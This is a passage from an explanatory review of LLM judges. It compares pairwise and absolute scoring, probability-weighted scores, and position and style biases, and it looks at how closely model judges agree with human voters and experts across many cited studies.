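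Comparing may have helped here because the models knew little about the candidates. To say that a question is harder than 70% of the others, a judge needs some idea of the other questions and the candidates. Saying which of two questions is harder requires less of this knowledge. But extra comparisons didn't make up for poor judgement. One model's correlation on the second exam was 0.056 with five comparisons per question and 0.062 with 40.

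Using a better model worked about as well as using a better format. Single ratings from Claude Opus 5 reached correlations of 0.443 and 0.488 on questions held back for testing. The best combinations of open models' comparisons, their own answers to the questions and other features reached 0.447 and 0.494, a negligible difference. Xiong and colleagues didn't ask Claude Opus 5 to compare questions, so we don't know whether doing so would have improved its results.

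### Ordering papers and placing them on a scale

So far, the judge has only had to put outputs in the right order. A conference deciding which papers to accept also needs to know which ones are good enough, and a judge that orders items well can still place them inaccurately on a scale.

The harsh and lenient judges in the first section ranked three answers in the same order but passed different numbers of them. Someone who knows how lenient a judge is can raise the pass mark to compensate without collecting new judgements.

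Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found this problem in papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 232 submissions, chosen to cover the range of human scores. The model scored each paper from 1 to 10. It also compared papers in pairs, about ten comparisons per paper, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

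Both methods ordered the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.422 for scoring and 0.410 for Elo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a pass mark of 6, however, scoring flagged only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had rated below 6, while Elo flagged 66.4%.

The cause was where the scores fell on the scale. Human scores averaged 5.2, but GPT-4o-mini's averaged about 7.3, and 97% of its scores were between 6 and 8. The Elo ratings had no natural position on the scale, so the researchers rescaled them, giving the lowest-rated paper a 1 and the highest a 10. The rescaled ratings averaged about 5.8, close to the pass mark, so many papers fell below it.

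Comparisons alone still can't show which papers are good enough. The stretching worked here because Huang and Zhou deliberately chose papers from across the scale.

Huang and Zhou then set a separate pass mark for each method so that each would reject 59.5% of papers, the share that reviewers had scored below 6 among all 11,513 submissions with human scores. Scoring now agreed with the human decisions slightly better than Elo did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.112 against 0.079. It also needed only three requests per paper, compared with 12.5 for Elo.

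Scoring also did better when both methods used the same number of requests. On the smaller set, averaging five scores per paper raised the rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482, compared with 0.410 for Elo. Part of that difference may be due to Elo, which updates its ratings one result at a time. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once might have produced a better ranking from the same comparisons.

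Neither method was good enough to decide which papers to accept. Rejecting every paper would have matched the human decisions 59.5% of the time, and no method beat that. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly small model, and it read only the abstracts. Of the two other models tested, one ordered papers much less accurately than GPT-4o-mini in every format. The result is therefore better evidence about how to compare scoring methods than about how well current models review papers.

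Moving the pass mark corrects only where scores fall on the scale. It can't separate papers that have the same score. GPT-4o-mini gave its highest score to 87 of the 232 papers, so its scores couldn't identify a top 20. Landesberg found the same limit when adjusting five judges' scores with a curve that never reversed their order. The adjustment raised the overall correlation with reference scores by about 23% on average, but the judges became no better at choosing between replies.

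### Reading the whole distribution

A developer who can see a model's probabilities can avoid many ties without asking for comparisons. Instead of taking the likeliest score, the developer averages all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

average score = Σ (score × probability of that score) / Σ (probability of that score)

The division is needed because the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores. Suppose one reply has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

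Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with four models. The averages were more accurate than the most likely answers in 92 of 120 cases, which included comparisons as well as scores. When GPT-4o scored replies without first explaining its reasoning, using the averages raised accuracy on one large set of pairs from 84.0% to 88.0%. The most likely scores had tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages put 72% of those in the right order. Breaking these ties accounted for 3.7 points of the 4-point improvement.

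The table shows results on that set, RewardBench. Each model judged with and without a written explanation, and the table gives the better of the two results.

| Judge | Likeliest score | Average score | Likeliest verdict | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 56.3% | 63.9% |
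| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 59.6% | 69.7% |

GPT-4o is still more accurate when comparing than when scoring, but the difference falls from 4.6 points to 2.5 when both formats use the averages. The three small models score more accurately than they compare in every case. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a fairly powerful model can make good use of seeing both replies at once. However, Liusie and colleagues found earlier that small models did better by comparing. The two studies used different models and tasks, so model size alone probably doesn't determine which format is better.

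Licht and colleagues found a clearer advantage for scores. Their models judged how much fear survey answers expressed about immigration, how negative campaign adverts were, and how much politicians were grandstanding in hearings. Comparison worked better than taking the model's likeliest score, but usually no better than taking its average score. The table gives the rank correlation with human judgements for Qwen-2.5-72B, which was given five worked examples.

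| Texts | Average scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Negativity of adverts | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The scores did well even though the human reference came from pairwise comparisons. But they matched the order of the texts better than their positions on the scale. On the first and third sets of texts, the model's average scores were farther from the human values than the estimates from its comparisons were. Someone studying which speeches involve the most grandstanding could use the scores, while someone measuring how much two speeches differ in grandstanding would have reason to prefer the comparisons.

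A finer scale is a less reliable remedy. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied 20% of the time instead of 17%, and the accuracy of its average scores fell from 88.0% to 86.7%. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which evaluates records of AI agents' work, found that a finer scale instead raised the accuracy of average scores from 73.1% to 77.5%.

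### When the distribution doesn't help

Averaging does little if the model puts nearly all its probability on one score. Licht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B concentrated its probability so heavily that its average scores bunched almost as badly as its most likely ones. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B often had the same most likely scores but spread its probability more widely, so averaging helped it more.

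Asking a judge to write an explanation before scoring can cause the same problem. Once a model has written that a reply is clear but incomplete, its score is largely settled. On RewardBench, writing an explanation first cut the typical spread of GPT-4o's score distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Llama-3.1-8B's average scores were 79.3% accurate without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Wang and colleagues tried only one prompt of each kind, and didn't test models that reason at length before answering.

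Companies may also hide the probabilities. When Licht and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. For more than 90% of texts, at least one of the nine scores was missing from those 20. A token outside the top 20 has a probability below 5%, usually far below, so the average may still be close to correct.

Where no probabilities are available, a developer can ask for the score several times and average the answers, as long as the model's settings allow its answers to vary. With enough repetitions, the result approaches the average that the probabilities would give. Huang and Zhou averaged five scores per paper and overtook Elo, while Landesberg averaged GPT-5's scores and gained only three points. Landesberg's 20-point advantage for comparing and Yu's advantage of eight to ten points were both measured against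 single written scores, so some of each advantage might disappear if the scores were averages too.

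## How order, style and forced choice distort comparisons

Absolute ratings can hide real differences by giving two outputs the same score. Pairwise comparisons seldom end in ties, but a judge that nearly always names a winner may choose for the wrong reason. It may favour whichever output comes first, or one with an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone. If the two outputs are equally good, naming either one the winner is a mistake.

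### When the order decides

A judge has *position bias* if its verdict depends on where the outputs appear. Researchers test for this by showing the judge each pair twice, the second time in reverse order. *Order consistency* is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same output both times. When Zheng and colleagues ran this test in 2023, every LLM judge they tested had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer.

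*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on chat questions and software tasks. It also repeated some comparisons in the same order, which separates position bias from noise.

| Judge | Same verdict when repeated (chat) | Same choice after swapping (chat) | Same choice after swapping (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 82% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 82% | 76% |
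| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89% | 57% | 23% |

GPT-4o almost always made the same choice when given the same prompt again, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice on about a quarter of the chat pairs, which is too many for noise to explain.

The direction of the bias also varied by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall lean on chat questions but favoured the second answer on software tasks. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated several political science studies with automated judges, found a similar difference between two studies. Swapping the order changed 8.8% of verdicts in one and 8.5% in the other, while repeating identical requests changed only 1.4%. The model favoured the second statement in the first study but had almost no overall lean in the other. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's lean on one task will be the same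 on another.

### Why order matters most for close pairs

We can add position bias to the Bradley-Terry model by giving the judge a fixed lean towards the first output:

P(better output wins when first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + lean)))

P(better output wins when second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − lean)))

With a lean of 1, the model predicts these results:

| Gap | Better output wins when first | Better output wins when second |
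|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |

The lean toward the first output is the same in every row, but the better output loses 44 points when it moves from first to second at a gap of 0.5 and only 10 points at a gap of 3. Position has more effect on close pairs because the outputs differ little in quality.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern. Judges were more consistent when the quality gap was larger, while the length of the answers made little difference. However, they calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. A chatbot got a full win when the judge chose its answer in both orders and half a win when the judge contradicted itself. The gap was the distance between the chatbot's win rate and 50%. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the highest possible win rate is 60% plus half of the other 40%, or 80%, so the gap can't exceed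 30 points. A large gap therefore requires high consistency, and part of the link between them comes from how the gap was calculated. The formula gives an independent reason to expect the link, but a proper test would measure the gap with separate reference scores.

### When style decides

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied what they call *distracted evaluation*, in which an irrelevant feature affects a judge's verdict. They tested four open models as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and could call a tie. They also rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, and the researchers weighted the possible scores by their probabilities.

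The first experiment used chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. After a judge chose between two answers, another model rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style, with instructions not to change its content. For example, a chatbot had wrongly answered a puzzle by saying that 15 people got on a bus (the right answer is 38), and the assertive version called this "indisputable". The judge then evaluated the pair again.

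| Style added to the losing answer | Comparisons that flipped | Score-based verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The larger Llama model flipped more of its comparisons than the smaller one (37.8% against 32.8%), while the larger Qwen model flipped fewer (32.3% against 38.0%).

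The second experiment used 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as using bullet points or including a certain word. Judges evaluated an answer that followed all the rules and a restyled version of it. They were told to consider only the rules, so the right verdict was a tie. When judges scored the answers, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they had the option.

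The rewriting sometimes introduced errors. In one published example, the answer must not contain the words "yes" or "no", but the assertive version calls the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart". The plain answer is better under that rule, so it would be wrong to call a tie or prefer the assertive version. One example doesn't show how common such errors were.

### Whether scores resist style or just miss it

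Tripathi and colleagues conclude that scores are more robust than comparisons, but a coarse score would also flip less often because it misses small changes. Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers are 6.3 and 6.1, and an assertive rewrite adds 0.3 to the second. In a comparison, the second answer now wins by 6.4 to 6.3. If the judge has to give whole numbers, both answers get a 6 before and after the rewrite. The rewrite biases the judge equally in both formats, but it changes only the result of the comparison.

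Tripathi and colleagues' scores may well have been this coarse. Weighted averages would rarely be exactly equal, so ties in 85% to 93% of cases suggest that the final scores were whole numbers. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have done even better in both experiments, because it would never flip and would always tie equal answers. The researchers note that the flip rate doesn't measure accuracy.

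Their third experiment paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. The two larger models judged each pair twice, once with the worse answer written in a plain style and once with it written in an assertive style.

| Rules broken by the worse answer | Comparing, when that answer is assertive | Scoring, when that answer is assertive |
|---|---|---|
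| One | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Two | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Three | Accuracy falls less | Accuracy stays about the same |

Without the assertive style, both formats generally identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke several rules. A judge can't do well on this test by being insensitive to differences between answers, because a tie counts as wrong, so the result is much better evidence for scoring than the flip rates are. But it covers only two judges, one style and one kind of task. That task, checking an answer against a list of rules, should suit scoring because the judge doesn't need a second answer to do it.

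The researchers also ranked six chatbots and then made the answers of the bottom three more assertive. Those chatbots rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons and less in the one based on scores. But the score-based ranking wasn't obviously better, because it put GPT-4, probably the strongest of the six, in the bottom three, below the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

### Ordinary pairs and misleading pairs

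*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of pairwise comparison and absolute rating on two sets of pairs. In one set, of 319 misleading pairs, the worse answer looked impressive but didn't follow the instruction. The other set had 1,131 judgements of ordinary chatbot answers.

| Judge | Misleading, scoring | Misleading, comparing | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing |
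|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Scoring was more accurate than comparing on the misleading pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36.1% is worse than guessing, so it favored the misleading answers. For GPT-4o, the advantage of scoring on misleading pairs was only two points, which could be due to chance.

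The researchers used probability-weighted averages to score the misleading pairs, so coarse scores don't explain the results on those pairs. They used whole-number scores on the ordinary pairs, which put scoring at a disadvantage. But when they tested another 358 ordinary pairs with weighted averages, pairwise comparison still did better than scoring for all four judges, by 4 to 12 points.

Judges often chose the worse answer despite identifying its flaw. Researchers read one judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts, and 64 correctly described the worse answer's flaw. In another case, a prompt asked for an example of artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a long list of applications over a description of one robot vacuum cleaner, and praised the list's breadth. When it assessed each answer separately before choosing, it noted that the prompt asked for a single example and chose the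 vacuum cleaner.

Comparing two outputs can also remove a bias if both share the feature that causes it. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges' scores shifted with the language of the answer, but when two answers were in the same language, judges scored the better one higher about equally often in each language. The bias does not cancel when the two answers are in different languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness or Fluency?* that most of the judges they tested favoured the English answer in such pairs.

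### The two meanings of a tie

Style seems to matter most when nothing else separates the answers. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini which of two short factual answers was more correct, and gave it the right answer for reference. Some answers were assertive, while others began with phrases such as "I think" or "probably".

| Pair | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
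|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the assertive one almost always won, but it almost never won when it was wrong. We can think of style as another bias, which decides a comparison only when it is larger than the difference in quality between the answers. In this study, the reference answer made factual errors easy to see. Tripathi and colleagues' judges had to check formatting rules themselves, and an assertive tone often hid a real fault.

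GPT-4o-mini also judged each answer on its own as right or wrong, and was 99.8% accurate for both styles. But a yes-or-no verdict can't record a small preference, so the judge may still have favored one style.

A tie is correct when two answers are equally good, but it loses information when one is slightly better. When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in Landesberg's data, it often detected a difference between them when comparing them directly. A high tie rate is therefore desirable on Tripathi and colleagues' pairs, which were equal in quality, but not on Landesberg's, which were unequal.

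Which format looks better depends on how many of the pairs are equal in quality. Suppose 50 of 100 pairs are equal, and a judge can pick the better output in 75% of the others. The judge gets 50 pairs right by always calling a tie, and about 38 by never calling one. If only 20 pairs are equal, always calling a tie gets 20 right and never calling one gets 60.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that verdicts without a tie option can't show how often a judge would prefer A, prefer B or call a tie if ties were allowed. If A gets 60% of the forced choices, the judge might prefer A 60% of the time and B 40%. Or it might prefer A 30% of the time, prefer B 20% and call a tie in the other 50%, picking A in 60% of those ties when forced to choose.

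A wrong verdict also does more harm in some uses than in others. Someone choosing between two equally good replies loses nothing by sending the more assertive one. But if a developer trains a chatbot on thousands of verdicts that always favor the assertive reply, the chatbot learns to sound sure of itself. Random picks would have favored neither style on average.

### When the verdict changes from one run to the next

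The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave competing answers nearly equal scores, and their verdicts often changed from one run to the next. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared two good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question.

Flip rates varied widely around the average. The median question had a flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of questions had a rate above 20%. One question reached 56%, which is possible because the judges could also call a tie. The chance that two single runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If a judge picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs give different winners 32% of the time.

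Some of these flips come from the order of the answers, which also varied at random between runs. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and setting it to zero cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still had a flip rate of 50%. The paper suggests that small variations in the provider's computing caused this, but a judge that always picked the same position would also have a 50% flip rate if the order still varied.

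A judge needed 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. On the less stable half of the questions, it needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure stability rather than accuracy.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for position bias is to choose the order at random for each pair. This needs no extra judgements, and over many pairs it stops the bias from favouring one system. But the judge will still get some individual pairs wrong because of their order.

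Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of requests. Developers often count a win only if the judge picks the same output both times, and treat inconsistent verdicts as ties. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.5 and a lean of 1, the better output wins 82% of the time when shown first and 38% when shown second. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks the better output both times in 31% of cases, picks the worse one both times in 11%, and gives inconsistent verdicts in 58%.

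If each tie counts as half right, the accuracy is 31% plus half of 58%, or 60%. A single comparison in random order has exactly the same accuracy. This is true for any two win probabilities p₁ and p₂:

p₁p₂ + ½ × [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] = ½ × (p₁ + p₂)

The second request shows which verdicts to trust, though it doesn't make the judge more accurate on average. When the judge in the example is consistent, it is right 73% of the time. However, more than half of the pairs become ties even though one output is better.

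A developer who can see the judge's probabilities can keep more of this information. Zhang and colleagues show that judging both orders is enough to separate preference from position bias if the bias is a fixed lean. The average of the two log-odds gives the gap, and half their difference gives the lean. In the example, the log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, so the gap is 0.5 and the lean is 1. With only one order, the developer can't tell a strong preference from a strong lean.

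Correcting for position bias can have little benefit if the final result already combines many comparisons. In *LCES* (2025), a study of essay scoring, reversing the order of the two essays changed 51.4% of Mistral-7B's verdicts on one set of essays. The correction raised the agreement (weighted kappa) between its final scores and the reference scores from 0.510 to 0.536. For GPT-4o-mini, it lowered agreement slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658.

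Showing both orders doesn't remove a preference for style, because an assertive answer is just as assertive when it comes second. Tripathi and colleagues' judges saw both orders and could call ties, but they still favoured the restyled answers. A stricter instruction can help, but it has a drawback that Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They added source labels and other citation-like features to one of two answers with the same content. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with these features 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

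Increasingly firm instructions to ignore citations eventually removed this preference, and the judges still recognised clear factual errors at least 93% of the time. But they also began to call ties when one answer was moderately better. In these pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but a step in the reasoning was missing or weaker in the one with citations. Two people had independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. Testing the strict prompt only on equal answers and obvious errors would not have revealed this problem.

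Zhao and colleagues did better by using one request to remove the citations while keeping the reasoning, and another to compare the results. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate pairs. This takes two requests per comparison, and the developer has to know in advance which feature to remove.

Jeong and colleagues tested a more general method, in which the judge assesses each answer separately and then uses both assessments to compare them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 each became about three points less accurate. The method needs an extra request for each answer, but a developer can reuse the assessments whenever the same answer appears in another pair.

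### Order and style effects in people

People don't always have a large position bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order of the answers swapped. Human judges and the LLM judge both gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. But people were better at declining to choose. When both answers contained made-up information, the LLM named a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people.

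The evidence on style is mixed. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s that found people simplify complex choices by relying on limited information. This makes it plausible that comparing outputs encourages people to focus on superficial features, but the research didn't directly test comparing against scoring.

*Peering Through Preferences* found the opposite in people, who gave higher scores to denser answers but preferred accurate ones when comparing pairs. Seeing an accurate answer beside an inaccurate one may have made the error easier to spot. If so, comparisons can draw attention to real faults as well as superficial strengths, and Tripathi and colleagues' results for language models may not apply to people.

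## How closely language models agree with people on pairs

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. This made GPT-4 look at least as reliable as a person, and developers soon adopted LLM judges widely. Later studies of much stronger models have often found lower agreement, as much because of the pairs and the people voting on them as because of the models.

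### What the 85% counted

The 58 experts, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers treated contradictory verdicts as ties. The table shows agreement on answers to the first questions.

| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
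|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The 85% covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons in which GPT-4 and the expert both named a winner. In the other 484, at least one of them called a tie, and the published figures imply that they agreed on only about a third. For two experts, the equivalent share was a little over a quarter. Leaving out ties raises both agreement rates because it removes the comparisons with the lowest agreement.

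*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that draws between chatbots are more common on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, where both chatbots may have given the right answer. Comparisons that end in a draw therefore aren't necessarily subtle.

Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look nearly as good as a strong one. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voter 64% of the time and GPT-3.5 54%, counting ties. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 83%. GPT-3.5 named a winner less often, partly because it contradicted itself more when the order of the answers changed, and the second calculation excluded those contradictions.

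GPT-4 also scored the MT-Bench answers one at a time, and the researchers turned these scores into verdicts on pairs. When ties were excluded, the verdicts matched the experts' 85% of the time, the same rate as GPT-4's direct comparisons. With ties included, they matched 60% of the time, because separate scores produced more ties than direct comparisons did.

### How a judge can beat the human figure

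GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. A judge can do this without special insight if its choices vary less than people's do. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people chosen at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 80% of the time.

In the earlier example with unreliable labels, agreement was calculated from how often the judge and the labels were right. The same calculation in reverse implies that experts who agree with each other 81% of the time each pick the majority's choice 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, which implies that it picked the majority's choice 94% of the time.

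The same calculation gives a less favorable result for a model that judged professional work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, that take a professional seven hours on average. People from the relevant occupation compared finished work without being told who or what produced it, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers also trained a model to make the same comparisons.

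| | Two experts agree | Model and expert agree | Expert picks majority's choice | Model picks majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, without ties | 81% | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| GDPval | 71% | 66% | 82% | 75% |

The last two columns are rough estimates because they assume that all pairs are equally hard, errors are independent and graders never declare a tie. But they suggest that the model was further behind the experts than the five-point difference in agreement implies. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the model a full substitute for expert graders.

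### Five newer judges and 4,000 votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether newer models agree with the visitors who vote on Chatbot Arena. Han and Kim set their predictions and analysis before collecting verdicts, but they dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some results. The remaining five models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots, seeing each pair in both orders. Each pair had a single visitor vote from 2025 that named a winner.

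Han and Kim expected the judges to disagree with voters on many individual pairs but still rank the chatbots in nearly the same order. They predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median Kendall's correlation between rankings above 0.8. The median kappa was below 0.6, but the median correlation did not exceed 0.8.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Correlation with voters' ranking | Chatbot pairs in a different order (of 36) |
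|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

The median kappa was 0.22 and the median rank correlation was 0.67. Results were similar for English and other languages. The rank correlations are coarse because there were only nine chatbots, but the range from 0.17 to 0.89 is too wide to dismiss. A ranking made with GPT-6 Luna would have had little relation to voters' preferences.

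The kappas are low partly because of how the study treated ties. Han and Kim removed votes that called a tie, but the judges could still call one, and each tie they called counted as a disagreement. If neither the voters nor the judges favoured one side of the screen, the kappas imply that when a judge named a winner, it agreed with the voter between about 54% of the time (Luna) and 70% (Flash-Lite). These rates are still far below the 87% that GPT-4 reached on the same site in 2023.

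Flash-Lite and Haiku, two cheap models, agreed with voters more than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. Their data suggest a more specific difference in how the models scored Anthropic's three chatbots, which voters ranked in the last three places. Compared with voters, Opus scored those chatbots 10 percentage points higher, Sonnet 7 points higher and Luna 25 points higher, while Haiku scored them 10 points lower and Flash-Lite 11 points lower.

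A judge that favors the bottom three chatbots more than voters do will tend to move them up the ranking. For example, Opus and Sonnet both put Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters put it seventh. A judge that favors them even less than voters do will leave them at the bottom, so the success of the two cheap judges may depend on which chatbots were in the test. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor result may not hold with other settings.

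### Why the figures differ so much

Agreement may have dropped from 87% in 2023 to 70% or less because the later comparisons were harder, so the drop doesn't mean that LLM judges got worse. The 2023 votes included comparisons between GPT-4 and much weaker models such as Dolly-12B, and judges agree with people far more often when two models differ that much. Han and Kim's nine chatbots were all among the better models of 2025, so their answers were probably much closer in quality.

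Measured agreement also depends on the number of votes per pair. If each voter has a 70% chance of picking the more popular output, a judge that always picks that output will agree with a single vote 70% of the time. The same judge will agree with the majority of three independent votes 78% of the time. *PARIKSHA*, the study of chatbots in ten Indian languages, used the majority vote of three native speakers. GPT-4's kappa with those majorities was 0.49, close to the 0.54 between the speakers themselves.

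Agreement also depends on who votes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote after a glance, while the GDPval experts studied each pair for an hour. For the news summaries discussed in the first section, models' scores were much closer to the experts' than to those of a panel that included crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed judgements from three experts and five crowd workers, using a statistical model that wasn't given each person's group, and found distinct patterns in the two groups' verdicts. But experts also disagree with each other. The GDPval experts considered style and layout as well as accuracy, and two of them disagreed on 29% of pairs.

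Some questions also call for knowledge that the judge may lack. *PARIKSHA* included general questions about health and finance, and others about local culture, such as why film actors rarely succeed in politics in Karnataka. On the general questions, GPT-4's kappa with people was 0.55, close to the 0.57 among people. On the cultural questions, it was 0.44, compared with 0.50 among people. The drop among people suggests that the cultural questions were harder or more a matter of taste for everyone, but GPT-4's agreement with people fell more.

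The format mattered more for GPT-4 than for people in that study. Kappa between people fell from 0.54 to 0.49 when they rated answers one at a time instead of comparing them, while kappa between GPT-4 and people fell from 0.49 to 0.31. GPT-4 gave higher ratings than people did and often missed made-up information.

### Panels of judges

The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges reproduced the voters' ranking less accurately than either Flash-Lite or Haiku did alone. Three of the five favored Anthropic's chatbots more than voters did, so they could outvote the other two. A panel might cancel out its judges' biases if those biases differ. Five judges who are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors, will produce a correct majority 76% of the time.

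Han and Kim also tested the common advice to trust a result more when a judge from another company confirms it. They looked at 23 pairs of chatbots for which the votes showed a clear winner.

| Judge or judges | Clear conclusions | Conclusions that matched voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
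| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

A second judge helped catch Luna's mistakes but left most of the comparisons undecided. Comparing Haiku's verdicts with Flash-Lite's didn't help, because both were wrong about the same pair. A developer without human votes couldn't tell which situation applied.

A large panel of models can all choose the same answer and still disagree with voters. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, published an analysis in September 2026. As Han and Kim describe it, twelve models judged 1,460 English-language pairs from that year. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter also chose it only 60.6% of the time. The models agreed with one another much more often than with voters.

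If twelve judges were each right 65% of the time and made independent errors, a unanimous verdict would be wrong only about once in 1,700 cases. So either the judges shared preferences that voters lacked, or the votes were unreliable. Unreliable votes alone could produce the figure. If voters would split 60 to 40 over a pair, a panel that always picks the more popular answer will agree with 60% of them. However, unanimous verdicts should be more common on pairs with a large quality gap, where voters should also agree more easily, so shared preferences probably played some part.

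Han and Kim found that Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the pairs where each named a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. This doesn't prove that the judges had a common bias, because a careless vote makes every competent judge disagree with it. When Han and Kim combined many votes on each pair of chatbots, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23, which suggests that careless or unusual votes explain much of the shared disagreement. Collecting several votes on each pair of answers would be a better test.

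### Where models are steadier than single voters

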